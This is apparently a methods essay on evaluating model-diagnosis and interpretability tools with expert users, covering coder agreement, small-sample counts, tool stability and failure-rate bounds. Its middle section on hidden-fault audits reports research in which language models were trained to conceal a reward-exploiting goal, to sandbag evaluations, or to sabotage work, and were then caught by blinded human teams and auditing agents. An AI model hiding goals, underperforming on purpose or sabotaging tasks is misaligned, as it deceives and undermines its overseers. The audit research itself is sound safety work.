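| Dividing a large set of transcripts between several coders | Yes, on a shared portion before they divide the rest |
| Reporting how many experts did or believed something | Usually, and especially if the coding needs interpretation |

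McDonald and colleagues make a strong case for reporting a figure for agreement when findings depend on counts. They also warn that demanding agreement can make researchers less sensitive to complex ideas. This is a real risk if the most valuable comment comes from one expert whom nobody else understood. A more recent paper, *Performing Rigor* (2026), analyzes 919 publications that cite their guidelines. It similarly warns that researchers' statements of their own background and perspective can become a formality that takes attention away from interpretation.

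Virginia Tech's *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability* explains that an agreement figure is meaningful only if the coders work separately before they discuss the material. In the imagined study, two coders could develop the codes together on four transcripts and then code the other eight independently. They shouldn't know how many correct picks each expert made, or they may see careful reasoning wherever the score was high.

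It is better to calculate agreement between coders over individual explanations than over experts. Suppose two coders decide whether each of the 12 experts tested a suspected cause. If each coder says yes for six experts and they agree on ten of the 12, Cohen's kappa is 0.67. With one disagreement fewer it would be 0.83, and with one more it would be 0.50. If the coders instead judge all 72 explanations of individual images, one disagreement changes kappa by only about 0.03, although the explanations aren't fully independent because each expert gives six.

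### Counts from a dozen people

Researchers should write "9 of 12 experts" rather than "75 per cent", because a percentage suggests more precision than 12 people can provide. The 95 per cent interval for 9 of 12 runs from about 47 to 91 per cent. A count of zero is also weak evidence. If one expert in ten would find the highlights distracting, a group of 12 has a 28 per cent chance of including no such expert.

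Readers also need to know whether the interviewer asked about the subject. If three of the twelve experts mention unprompted that the highlights distracted them, the other nine may have been distracted too. In the steering interviews, seven of the eight participants named at least one risk, but the interviewer had asked them to think of possible concerns. Five acknowledged unprompted that their conclusions about causes had limits, which is better evidence of caution.

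Each participant first examined a failure with a list of the components that had contributed most to the model's answer, and then received controls for changing them. In the interviews, two participants expressed strong trust in the explanations when they had only the list, because the explanations seemed plausible. After using the controls, six said they based their trust on how the model responded. This is a better reason for trust, but the controls always came second, so some of the change may be due to practice, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge. The interviews also can't show whether participants trusted correct explanations more than incorrect ones.

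Seven participants tested their ideas by turning suspicious components down, while only two turned helpful ones up. This may be because the list ranked components by their contribution to the wrong answer.

The most useful finding was that only one of the eight participants understood what the sliders did. Moving a slider changed how strongly a component responded to the current picture. Four participants thought they were adjusting the model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, and another thought the slider trained the model further. All eight corrected the model's output in both tasks, so their scores did not reveal it. The misunderstanding could matter in practice, because an engineer who thinks the slider retrains the model may believe that correcting the output for one picture has repaired the model.

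In both tasks, people could guess the cause from the pictures. In the first, written words were visible, and in the second, replacing a man with a woman made the model predict a lower-status job. One participant doubted that steering would add much in such obvious cases and asked for a task they couldn't work out on their own.

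## Hidden-fault audits, and AI agents in place of experts

Hidden-fault audits are a harder test than tasks in which the cause is visible in the pictures. A red team trains a model with a planted fault. A blue team that doesn't know what the fault is investigates the model with an agreed set of tools until a deadline, then states what it thinks is wrong. The red team can check the answer because it planted the fault.

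Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) proposed this format in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* to check whether audits of language models work. They gave a language model the goal of exploiting its reward model, the automated scorer that rates its answers during training, and trained it to conceal this goal. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, report that three of the four blinded teams found the goal. According to Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, teams did so partly by inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is encouraging for feature viewers, but four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, since the 95% interval for three successes in four attempts is about 30 to 95 per cent.

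### What an audit adds

In the imagined study, the researchers supply 200 images that include the failures, but auditors of a language model must come up with inputs themselves. A model that favours one country's interests only in discussions of policy will seem normal until someone asks it about policy. Auditors also have to choose tools and decide when they have enough evidence, so an audit tests the whole process from the first suspicion to a stated cause.

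Some audits include sound models as decoys. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a blue team of three or four people could identify models that deliberately underperform in tests. Of the team's five models, two underperformed and three were sound. The red team had also given models distracting habits, such as switching languages. After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, it had two right. Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct on average.

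If all five models had been faulty, a team could have scored perfectly by flagging every model. Decoys are therefore as important in an audit as the false-alarm rate is in blinded prediction. Taylor and colleagues had only one blue team, so they could not estimate how often such teams succeed.

The main drawback is that people can't repeat an audit once they know the fault. Taylor and colleagues got two results from one team by not telling it the first result until the end. The team did better in the second phase, but it knew the models well by then, so the new methods may not account for all of the improvement. Researchers who want to compare several tools need new teams or new faults, and new faults may be easier or harder to find.

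### AI agents as investigators

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools and work through a task in many steps. It can attempt the same audit hundreds of times if researchers erase its record of earlier runs. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an agent that attempted the audit by Marks and colleagues. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to keep pursuing its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42 per cent.

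Four independent runs with a 13 per cent success rate would include at least one success 43 per cent of the time. Pooling many runs should therefore have done better than 42 per cent, unless the agents tended to miss the same things or the pooling discarded correct findings. The agents are hard to compare with the human teams, because 42 per cent is within the uncertainty interval for the teams' success rate of three out of four. The developers had also used this audit while improving the agent, so the results may overstate its ability.

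### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues used agents to compare tools on a much larger scale. They gave each copy of a language model one of 14 faults, such as flattering users or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each fault with either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and used one of two kinds of further training to stop the model from confessing. These combinations produced 56 models.

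The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in all 13 conditions, and in 12 of them it also had an extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the fault, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. There were 16 runs for each model in each condition, or 11,648 in total.

| Addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
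|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers whose opening words are fixed | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one input at a time | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

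In the batch versions, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at once. The techniques didn't help the agent when it had to write the inputs itself, partly because it often didn't try them. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it.

Researchers would need roughly 75 teams of human auditors with the tool and 75 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 35.5 to 58 per cent. At three or four people per team, that is about 500 experts, which is why agents are an appealing alternative.

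Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool without an agent. They asked a language model to guess the fault from a fixed set of the tool's outputs, and had another model judge whether individual outputs contained strong evidence. Some tools that did well on these tests did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it: agents underuse good tools, are distracted by noisy ones, and fail to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. For example, agents that read summaries of test conversations questioned the audited model only about a third as often as agents without the summaries. In another case, the sparse autoencoder displayed features about programming-contest formats, which pointed to the faked solutions, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

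Developers of any diagnostic tool have to test whether users notice the right answer and know what to do with it, even after showing that the answer appears somewhere in the display.

The averages also combine very different results for different faults. With the summaries, agents found a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But for a model that withheld information to protect animals, they succeeded in 37 runs with the summaries and 60 without. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest type, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat.

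AuditBench is good evidence about how much these tools helped one agent. Its thousands of runs cover only 14 faults, so they are less informative about others. The measure of success is also generous, because a company that received ten different diagnoses, one of them correct, would still have to work out which one to act on.

### Predicting what an edit will change

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary language models rather than planting faults. They used the counterfactual version of blinded prediction to test whether tools help an agent understand that behaviour.

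In one case, the language model Gemma explained a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the investigating agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30. The original names, which suggest limits, apparently caused most of the errors.

The researchers produced the test material in four steps:

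1. They ran the model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. An agent read the responses and flagged unexpected behaviour.
3. The agent edited the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit.
4. A language model judged whether the experiments supported the agent's explanation.

They then turned the edits into claims that a given edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They used only clear cases, where a claim was true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The correct answers therefore came from running the model and didn't depend on anyone's explanation being right.

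A separate agent read the original conversation and the proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. An activation oracle answers questions about this activity, a natural-language autoencoder describes it in sentences, and a sparse autoencoder lists the active features. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the agent rates a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

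| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The result was the same for a second model under study and when the agents could consult the tools more often.

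Opus took the tools into account, but they misled it about as often as they helped. In one conversation, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals, but the user hadn't said which streamer. Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Such descriptions often mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that the detail caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims.

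The agents could not edit prompts or change the model's internal activity, because that would have meant running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The study therefore provides no evidence about steering tools like the one Labarta and colleagues tested. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody needs a prediction when the experiment is this easy to run. They see their test as a proxy for questions that no experiment can answer, and there is little reason to trust a tool on those harder questions if it fails on the easy ones.

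### Doubts about planted faults

These tools had helped in earlier audits with planted faults. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planting a fault leaves unusual traces. If a model is hiding a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation. But natural errors usually come from something already in the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min", so nothing looks out of place.

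Results from Szablewski and colleagues support this doubt. The researchers used seven training methods to give small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Some models were much easier to diagnose than others, even though the training was adjusted so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the model's original training data, often made it harder to find. No other method made quirks consistently easier or harder to find across quirks and tools.

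Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with hidden decision rules, such as when to recommend buying a car. On general conversation, these models scored an average of 86 per cent of the original model's score. Some answered only "yes" or "no" even when asked for a reason, so an auditor could not learn the rule simply by asking. Across 19 models from another collection, one interpretability tool worked better on models that had kept more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76).

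Researchers should therefore check that a model with a planted fault is otherwise normal. In the imagined study, they could test both the faulty classifier and an ordinary one on images of animals with plain backgrounds. If the faulty classifier scored much lower, the experts would have been diagnosing a generally poor classifier.

### Can agents replace the experts?

Agents read a tool's output as text, so testing with them can't show whether people overlook a panel or misread a colour scale. Agents also don't get tired or praise a tool to please its developer, as people may. Repeated runs of one agent differ by chance, whereas experts also differ in training and experience, so agreement between runs doesn't estimate agreement between experts. Anthropic found that its agents share some weaknesses with human auditors but also lose track of long investigations in ways that a person wouldn't.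 It therefore warns against confident conclusions about which tools would help people.

Few studies directly compare agents and experts using the same tool. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and included two models that were not saboteurs. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations across the five models, scored them and wrote reports. Only one of the three saboteurs could be identified from the agent's reports and average scores. A human auditor who had this material and could also read the conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours.

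The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations but left them out of its overall reports. The auditor found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The auditor and agent together did better than the agent alone, but nobody tested a person without the agent. The only auditor was a co-author who does the same job in the company's real audits, so other experts might not do as well.

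People who work with agents may also rely on them too much. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tested generative AI systems with and without help from agents. Their average success rate in provoking bad behaviour was 4.0 per cent without help and 14.2 per cent with it. But they often accepted the agents' verdicts and draft reports with few changes, which an experiment with agents alone would not have shown.

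Agents are also sensitive to details of the set-up. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that an automated auditor's results can depend on the background material it receives. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes that simulated answers vary with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options, and that researchers have to show that these answers resemble people's before using them to make claims about people. The evidence for this resemblance is mixed. *ConSim* (2025), which used language models to score explanations, cites earlier work in which the models' conclusions tended to match those of human studies. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones from four countries and concluded that the simulations were unreliable substitutes. Those users were customers making requests, though, and experts diagnosing a model might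 be easier or harder to imitate.

Agents are more clearly useful as a baseline. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an interpretability tool had suggested the cause of a model's odd behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older language models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model had the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. A tool's developers can run this check in an afternoon. If a language model can guess the cause without the tool, an expert's success with the tool is weaker evidence that the tool helped.

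Agents can also try out a study before people take part. In *UXAgent* (2025), five usability researchers examined data from 60 simulated visitors to a shopping website. They found the behaviour unlike that of real people but still helpful for improving a study's design. In the imagined study, the researchers could run an agent without highlights 100 times on each pool. If it blamed the background in 95 of the runs on one pool and 20 on the other, they would have good reason to suspect that the pools differed in difficulty, and could replace one before involving any of their 12 experts.

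## What the results say about reliability

A company that asks whether a diagnostic tool is reliable may have three different questions in mind, and each needs its own measurements.

| Question | What helps to answer it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool give the same output when someone runs it again? | Overlap between repeated runs, with other random seeds or other data | Experts' times, picks and opinions |
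| Do experts reach the same correct findings with it? | Shared correct picks, confirmed causes, blinded predictions and repeat sessions | Agreement without a check of correctness |
| Is the model dependable once they have finished? | Its error rate on a random sample of new instances, after any repair | The number of failures that experts found |

### Running the tool again

Many tools use random numbers, for instance to choose where a clustering algorithm starts, and a number called the seed determines the random sequence. Researchers can run a tool with 20 different seeds on the same model and images, then compare which images it highlights. In the imagined study, if two runs each highlighted 15 of the 200 images at random, they would have 1.1 images in common on average. If real runs have 9 in common, the tool is clearly responding to something in the images, but an expert given another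 run would still see six different images among the 15.

Some tools use no random numbers, so they give identical output every time. For these, the researchers can leave out a random tenth of the images before each run and compare the highlights among the images both runs included.

A tool can give consistent results that are consistently wrong. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) ran several slice-finding methods with five seeds on datasets with known faults. For each fault, they took the best-matching slice and counted how many of its ten most typical images belonged to the faulty group. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, Domino averaged 53 per cent, with a standard deviation of 9 points between seeds. Spotlight, another method, averaged 5 per cent with almost no variation. Two runs can also both score 50 per cent with different images, so researchers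 have to compare the images as well as the scores to tell whether a tool's output is stable.

The features an expert sees in a feature viewer can depend heavily on the random seed used to train the autoencoder behind it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seed. They counted a feature as shared if it had a counterpart in the other autoencoder with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. The two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features for a small language model and 30 per cent for the larger Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had convincing explanations, including one that responded to abbreviated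 country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An expert using an autoencoder trained with a different seed would not have seen that feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction of the model's activity much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. However, unstable features were also active less often, so they may matter to someone searching for rare failures.

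These percentages depend on the set-up. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), autoencoders with only 15 features matched 93 per cent of the time across five seeds. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports a 20 per cent overlap at a stricter threshold of 0.9, and the overlap rose with longer training. A stability figure for a feature viewer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of features, the length of training and the matching rule.

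Changing the data can alter a method's results as much as changing the seed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested methods that search a language model for a circuit, a small set of internal connections that accounts for a behaviour such as making verbs agree with nouns. They repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples of the input data. The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.56, so two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. With freshly generated datasets, the average was 0.79. Changing the method's settings sometimes had a larger effect. On one task, a circuit found with different settings had an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit.

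Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Better methods may reach this threshold. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average of 0.97 for its method across 40 seeds, but changing only the seed is an easier test than resampling the data.

Heatmaps are harder to assess because researchers have often retrained the model between runs. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared heatmaps from two classifiers of the same design, both trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, eight kinds of heatmap scored between 0.18 and 0.64, while networks trained to outline the collapsed lung scored 0.98. The low scores are a reason not to rely on a heatmap to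 show where the disease is, but they are weaker evidence against heatmaps as tools for diagnosing the model. The two classifiers may have relied on different parts of the X-ray, in which case accurate heatmaps should differ, so researchers have to keep the model fixed to test the tool alone.

The result also depends on the similarity measure. According to *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024), GradCAM heatmaps from different networks look alike overall because they consist of large blocks, but their brightest pixels overlap only modestly. An expert who looks mainly at the brightest area needs that area to be stable.

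### Bringing experts back

The same expert might also pick different images on another day. To measure this, researchers can invite a few experts to repeat part of the study after about a month. In the imagined study, the interviewer would have to wait until after this second session to tell these experts which picks were wrong.

Even with the same pool, comparing an expert's picks across two sessions is a poor test of reliability. An expert who makes ten correct picks each time may repeat only about three of them, which is no more overlap than two flawless experts would have with each other. Having the expert label the same 40 images again, in a new order, and state the cause again is more informative. An expert who blames sand in March and blur in April has not reached a dependable finding, even if both sessions produced six correct picks. With only four returning experts, the researchers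 should describe each case instead of calculating a coefficient.

A repeat session can make an expert look more consistent than they are, because people remember their earlier answers. Using a second pool with a new fault avoids this, but then researchers can compare only how well the expert did in each session.

### Other models and datasets

All 12 experts in the imagined study work on the same classifier. If the tool happens to suit that classifier, it will help all of them, and their results will look consistent. The data can't show whether the tool would fail on a different classifier.

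Suppose the benefit of the tool has a standard deviation of 2 correct picks between experts and 1.5 between classifiers. The uncertainty of the average benefit is then roughly:

standard error = √(2² / number of experts + 1.5² / number of classifiers)

| Experts | Classifiers | Standard error, in correct picks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 6, with two experts each | 0.8 |

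An ordinary analysis of 12 experts on one classifier would give a standard error of 0.6, because it includes only the variation between experts. That figure is right for a claim about this classifier but far too small for a claim about classifiers in general. Spreading the 12 experts over six classifiers would halve the uncertainty of the general claim, whereas adding 88 experts on the same classifier would barely reduce it. Each classifier would need its own planted faults and pools.

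Diagnostic tools can be much less accurate on programs they have not seen before. Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, studied software that diagnoses faults from the record of a training run, using thousands of runs of 38 programs with injected faults. Its accuracy on four types of fault was 47 per cent when the test runs came from programs it had already seen, but 28 per cent on new programs, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The software had partly learned to recognise the programs. Jahan calculated an uncertainty interval of 5 to 26 points for the 19-point drop by resampling whole programs, because runs of the same program are related.

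Konforti and colleagues' results also varied between datasets. Domino's average score on ordinary networks ranged from 44 to 75 per cent across four datasets, while the standard deviation between seeds was 3 to 12 points.

Developers can easily test a tool on many models before they involve any experts. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses a public benchmark with 886 settings, each consisting of a trained model and data with known faulty slices. The models all have the same basic design, so a tool that works on these settings may fail on models with other designs. But developers could use the benchmark to discover, for example, that a tool works on only half of the settings, then draw a few settings at random for a study with experts.

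A second dataset can also help confirm what a tool suggests about a model. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used slice-finding to investigate why classifiers of collapsed lungs performed differently for men and women. They repeated the analysis on ten random splits of each of two X-ray collections. The slices suggested that the classifiers relied on chest drains, the tubes used to treat the condition. In both collections, the classifiers were more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was visible. In one collection, they then compared men and women in test sets with equal shares of drains, and the difference in performance was no longer significant. The ten splits reuse the same patients, so they are weaker evidence than ten separate tests. The second collection and the test with equal shares of drains are more convincing.

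### Treating experts and instances as samples

A bootstrap that resamples both experts and images, like the one for blinded predictions, supports conclusions beyond those in the study. A mixed-effects model is an alternative that can also include classifiers. For the blinded predictions, it might take this form:

log-odds of a correct prediction = average + effect of the tool + expert + image + classifier

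The last three terms account for differences in the experts' skill, the difficulty of the images and the difficulty of the classifiers. The researchers should also let the tool's effect differ between experts and between classifiers, or the interval will be too narrow. If they test only one classifier, they have to drop the classifier term and limit their conclusion to that classifier. Two or three classifiers are too few to estimate the variation between them, so it is better to report the result for each separately.

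### Failures that nobody found

The length of a list of failures can reflect how well the experts searched or how reliable the model is. Even if the experts found all 30 failures in a pool, the classifier might also fail on photographs that the pool doesn't contain, such as those taken at night. In 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* noted that red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, had missed various faults in general-purpose AI models.

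To put a limit on the failure rate, researchers need a random sample of the images that the model will meet in use. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures among n independent images is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 300 images contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent. The imagined pools can't be used to calculate such a bound because the researchers deliberately made 15 per cent of the images in each pool failures.

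The same formula applies to people. Suppose the tool misleads none of the 12 experts, meaning that nobody names a wrong cause that the highlights suggested. The upper bound on the share of experts it misleads is still 22 per cent, so it might mislead more than one in five. To bring the bound below 5 per cent, the researchers would need to test about 60 experts and find that none was misled, and the bound would still apply only to this classifier.

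### Estimating what remains from the overlap

The overlap between two experts' correct finds can sometimes indicate how many failures remain in a pool. Biologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones are in a second catch.

Suppose two experts search a pool independently, without a tool. A check confirms ten finds from each, and four are the same. Expert B has found four of A's ten failures, or 40 per cent. If B is equally good at finding the others, B's ten finds are also 40 per cent of the total:

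estimated total = 10 × 10 / 4 = 25

Together, the two experts have found 16 of an estimated 25 failures, so about nine remain. This estimate is rough. If the pool contained 30 failures, 90% of such pairs would have found two to five of the same failures, and their estimates of the total would range from 50 down to 20.

Using more experts makes the estimate of the total number of failures steadier. Suppose six experts find 27 different failures, of which 8 were found by only one expert and 10 by exactly two. A common estimator adds 8² / (2 × 10) = 3.2 for the failures nobody found, giving a total of about 30.

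The method assumes that the pool of failures is fixed, each find is confirmed, the experts search independently, and all failures are about equally easy to find. In practice, experts tend to find the same obvious failures and miss the same subtle ones, so the simple formula usually underestimates the total.

A shared tool makes the underestimate much worse. If two experts pick at random from the same 15 highlights, each makes 3.3 correct finds on average, and they share 2.2. The formula then gives 3.3 × 3.3 / 2.2, or about 5, which is the number of real failures among the highlights. This estimate leaves out the other 25 failures in the pool. Researchers should therefore estimate the total only from finds made in the baseline condition, and treat even that estimate as a probable minimum.

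The choice of what to count also matters. In an experiment with *HiBug2*, fixing one slice of errors also improved the model on other slices that shared a property with it, such as a white object. The slices were partly symptoms of the same weakness, so counting each as a separate fault would have overstated the number of faults. Single images are easier to count, but the number of images shouldn't be taken as the number of causes, since a model can fail on several images for the same reason.

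### Reading the results together

| Pattern | Likely reading | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Faster, agreeing and wrong | The tool leads everyone to the same false failures | Whether the shared wrong picks were highlighted |
| Slower and more often right | The tool helps, or the experts simply took more care | Correct finds after equal time |
| No time gain but better predictions | Experts learned more about the model in the same time | Predictions on images that separate rival causes |
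| Warm interviews with no measured gain | Politeness, a benefit outside the task, or a study too small to detect one | The width of the intervals, and what experts say about their last project |
| A gain on one model and none on another | The tool suits some models or faults | More models, before any general claim |

Suppose the experts in the imagined study take 30 per cent less time with the tool. They average 4 correct picks in both conditions, and 26 correct predictions out of 40. They agree more when they use the tool, and ten of them praise the highlights.

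The tool probably saves time on this classifier, but the equal averages don't prove that it leaves correctness unchanged. With a standard deviation of 2 picks, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.3 to 1.3, so experts might make one fewer correct pick in ten with the tool. The extra agreement between experts isn't evidence of quality, since seeing the same highlights can produce it. The experts' praise may reflect how much quicker the work felt.

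Counting highlighted and unhighlighted picks separately helps show whether experts only follow the tool's highlights. Suppose the average expert with the tool picks seven highlighted images, of which three are correct, and three unhighlighted images, of which one is correct. Picking at random within each group would give 2.3 and 0.4 correct images, so the experts were using some judgement beyond following the highlights. But if only 9 of the tool's 15 highlights stay the same when the random seed changes, another team could start from a noticeably different list. The developers should fix this, perhaps by combining several runs, before they test the tool on a second classifier.

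None of these results would justify releasing the classifier. Someone would first have to repair it and measure its errors on a random sample of new photographs.

### What to fix in advance and what to publish

With four kinds of measurement and several ways to score each, almost any tool will look good on something. Preregistration limits this. The researchers deposit a dated plan in a public registry before they collect any data. For the imagined study, the plan should state:

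- the main outcome, which is the number of correct picks, and the smallest gain that would matter in practice
- the background test that decides whether a pick is correct
- the number of experts, the screening test and the reasons for excluding anyone
- the time limit and the treatment of experts who reach it
- the analysis, including which terms vary between experts and images
- the number of repeat runs of the tool and the measure of overlap
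- the result that would count against the tool

Pilot sessions can inform all of these choices, but the researchers should exclude the pilot data from the final analysis. They can still run other analyses afterwards if they label them exploratory.

Besides learning time and users' difficulties, Subramonyam and Hullman want papers on visual tools to report the datasets, the limits on scale and memory, the model's performance before and after changes, the settings and how the developers chose them, and the effort it took to find the examples in the paper. Effort matters because if the developers searched for three weeks to find one impressive example, other users shouldn't expect to find one in an afternoon. Only about a third of the 52 papers they reviewed gave performance figures to show that experts' insights had improved a model.

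A study with experts should also publish each person's anonymized times, picks and predictions, along with the images, the reference set, the instructions, the interview questions and the output of every repeat run. It should document small decisions too. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) re-examined a benchmark whose published description left several decisions unspecified. The methods' scores differed only in the second decimal place, and an undocumented choice could easily produce a gap that small.
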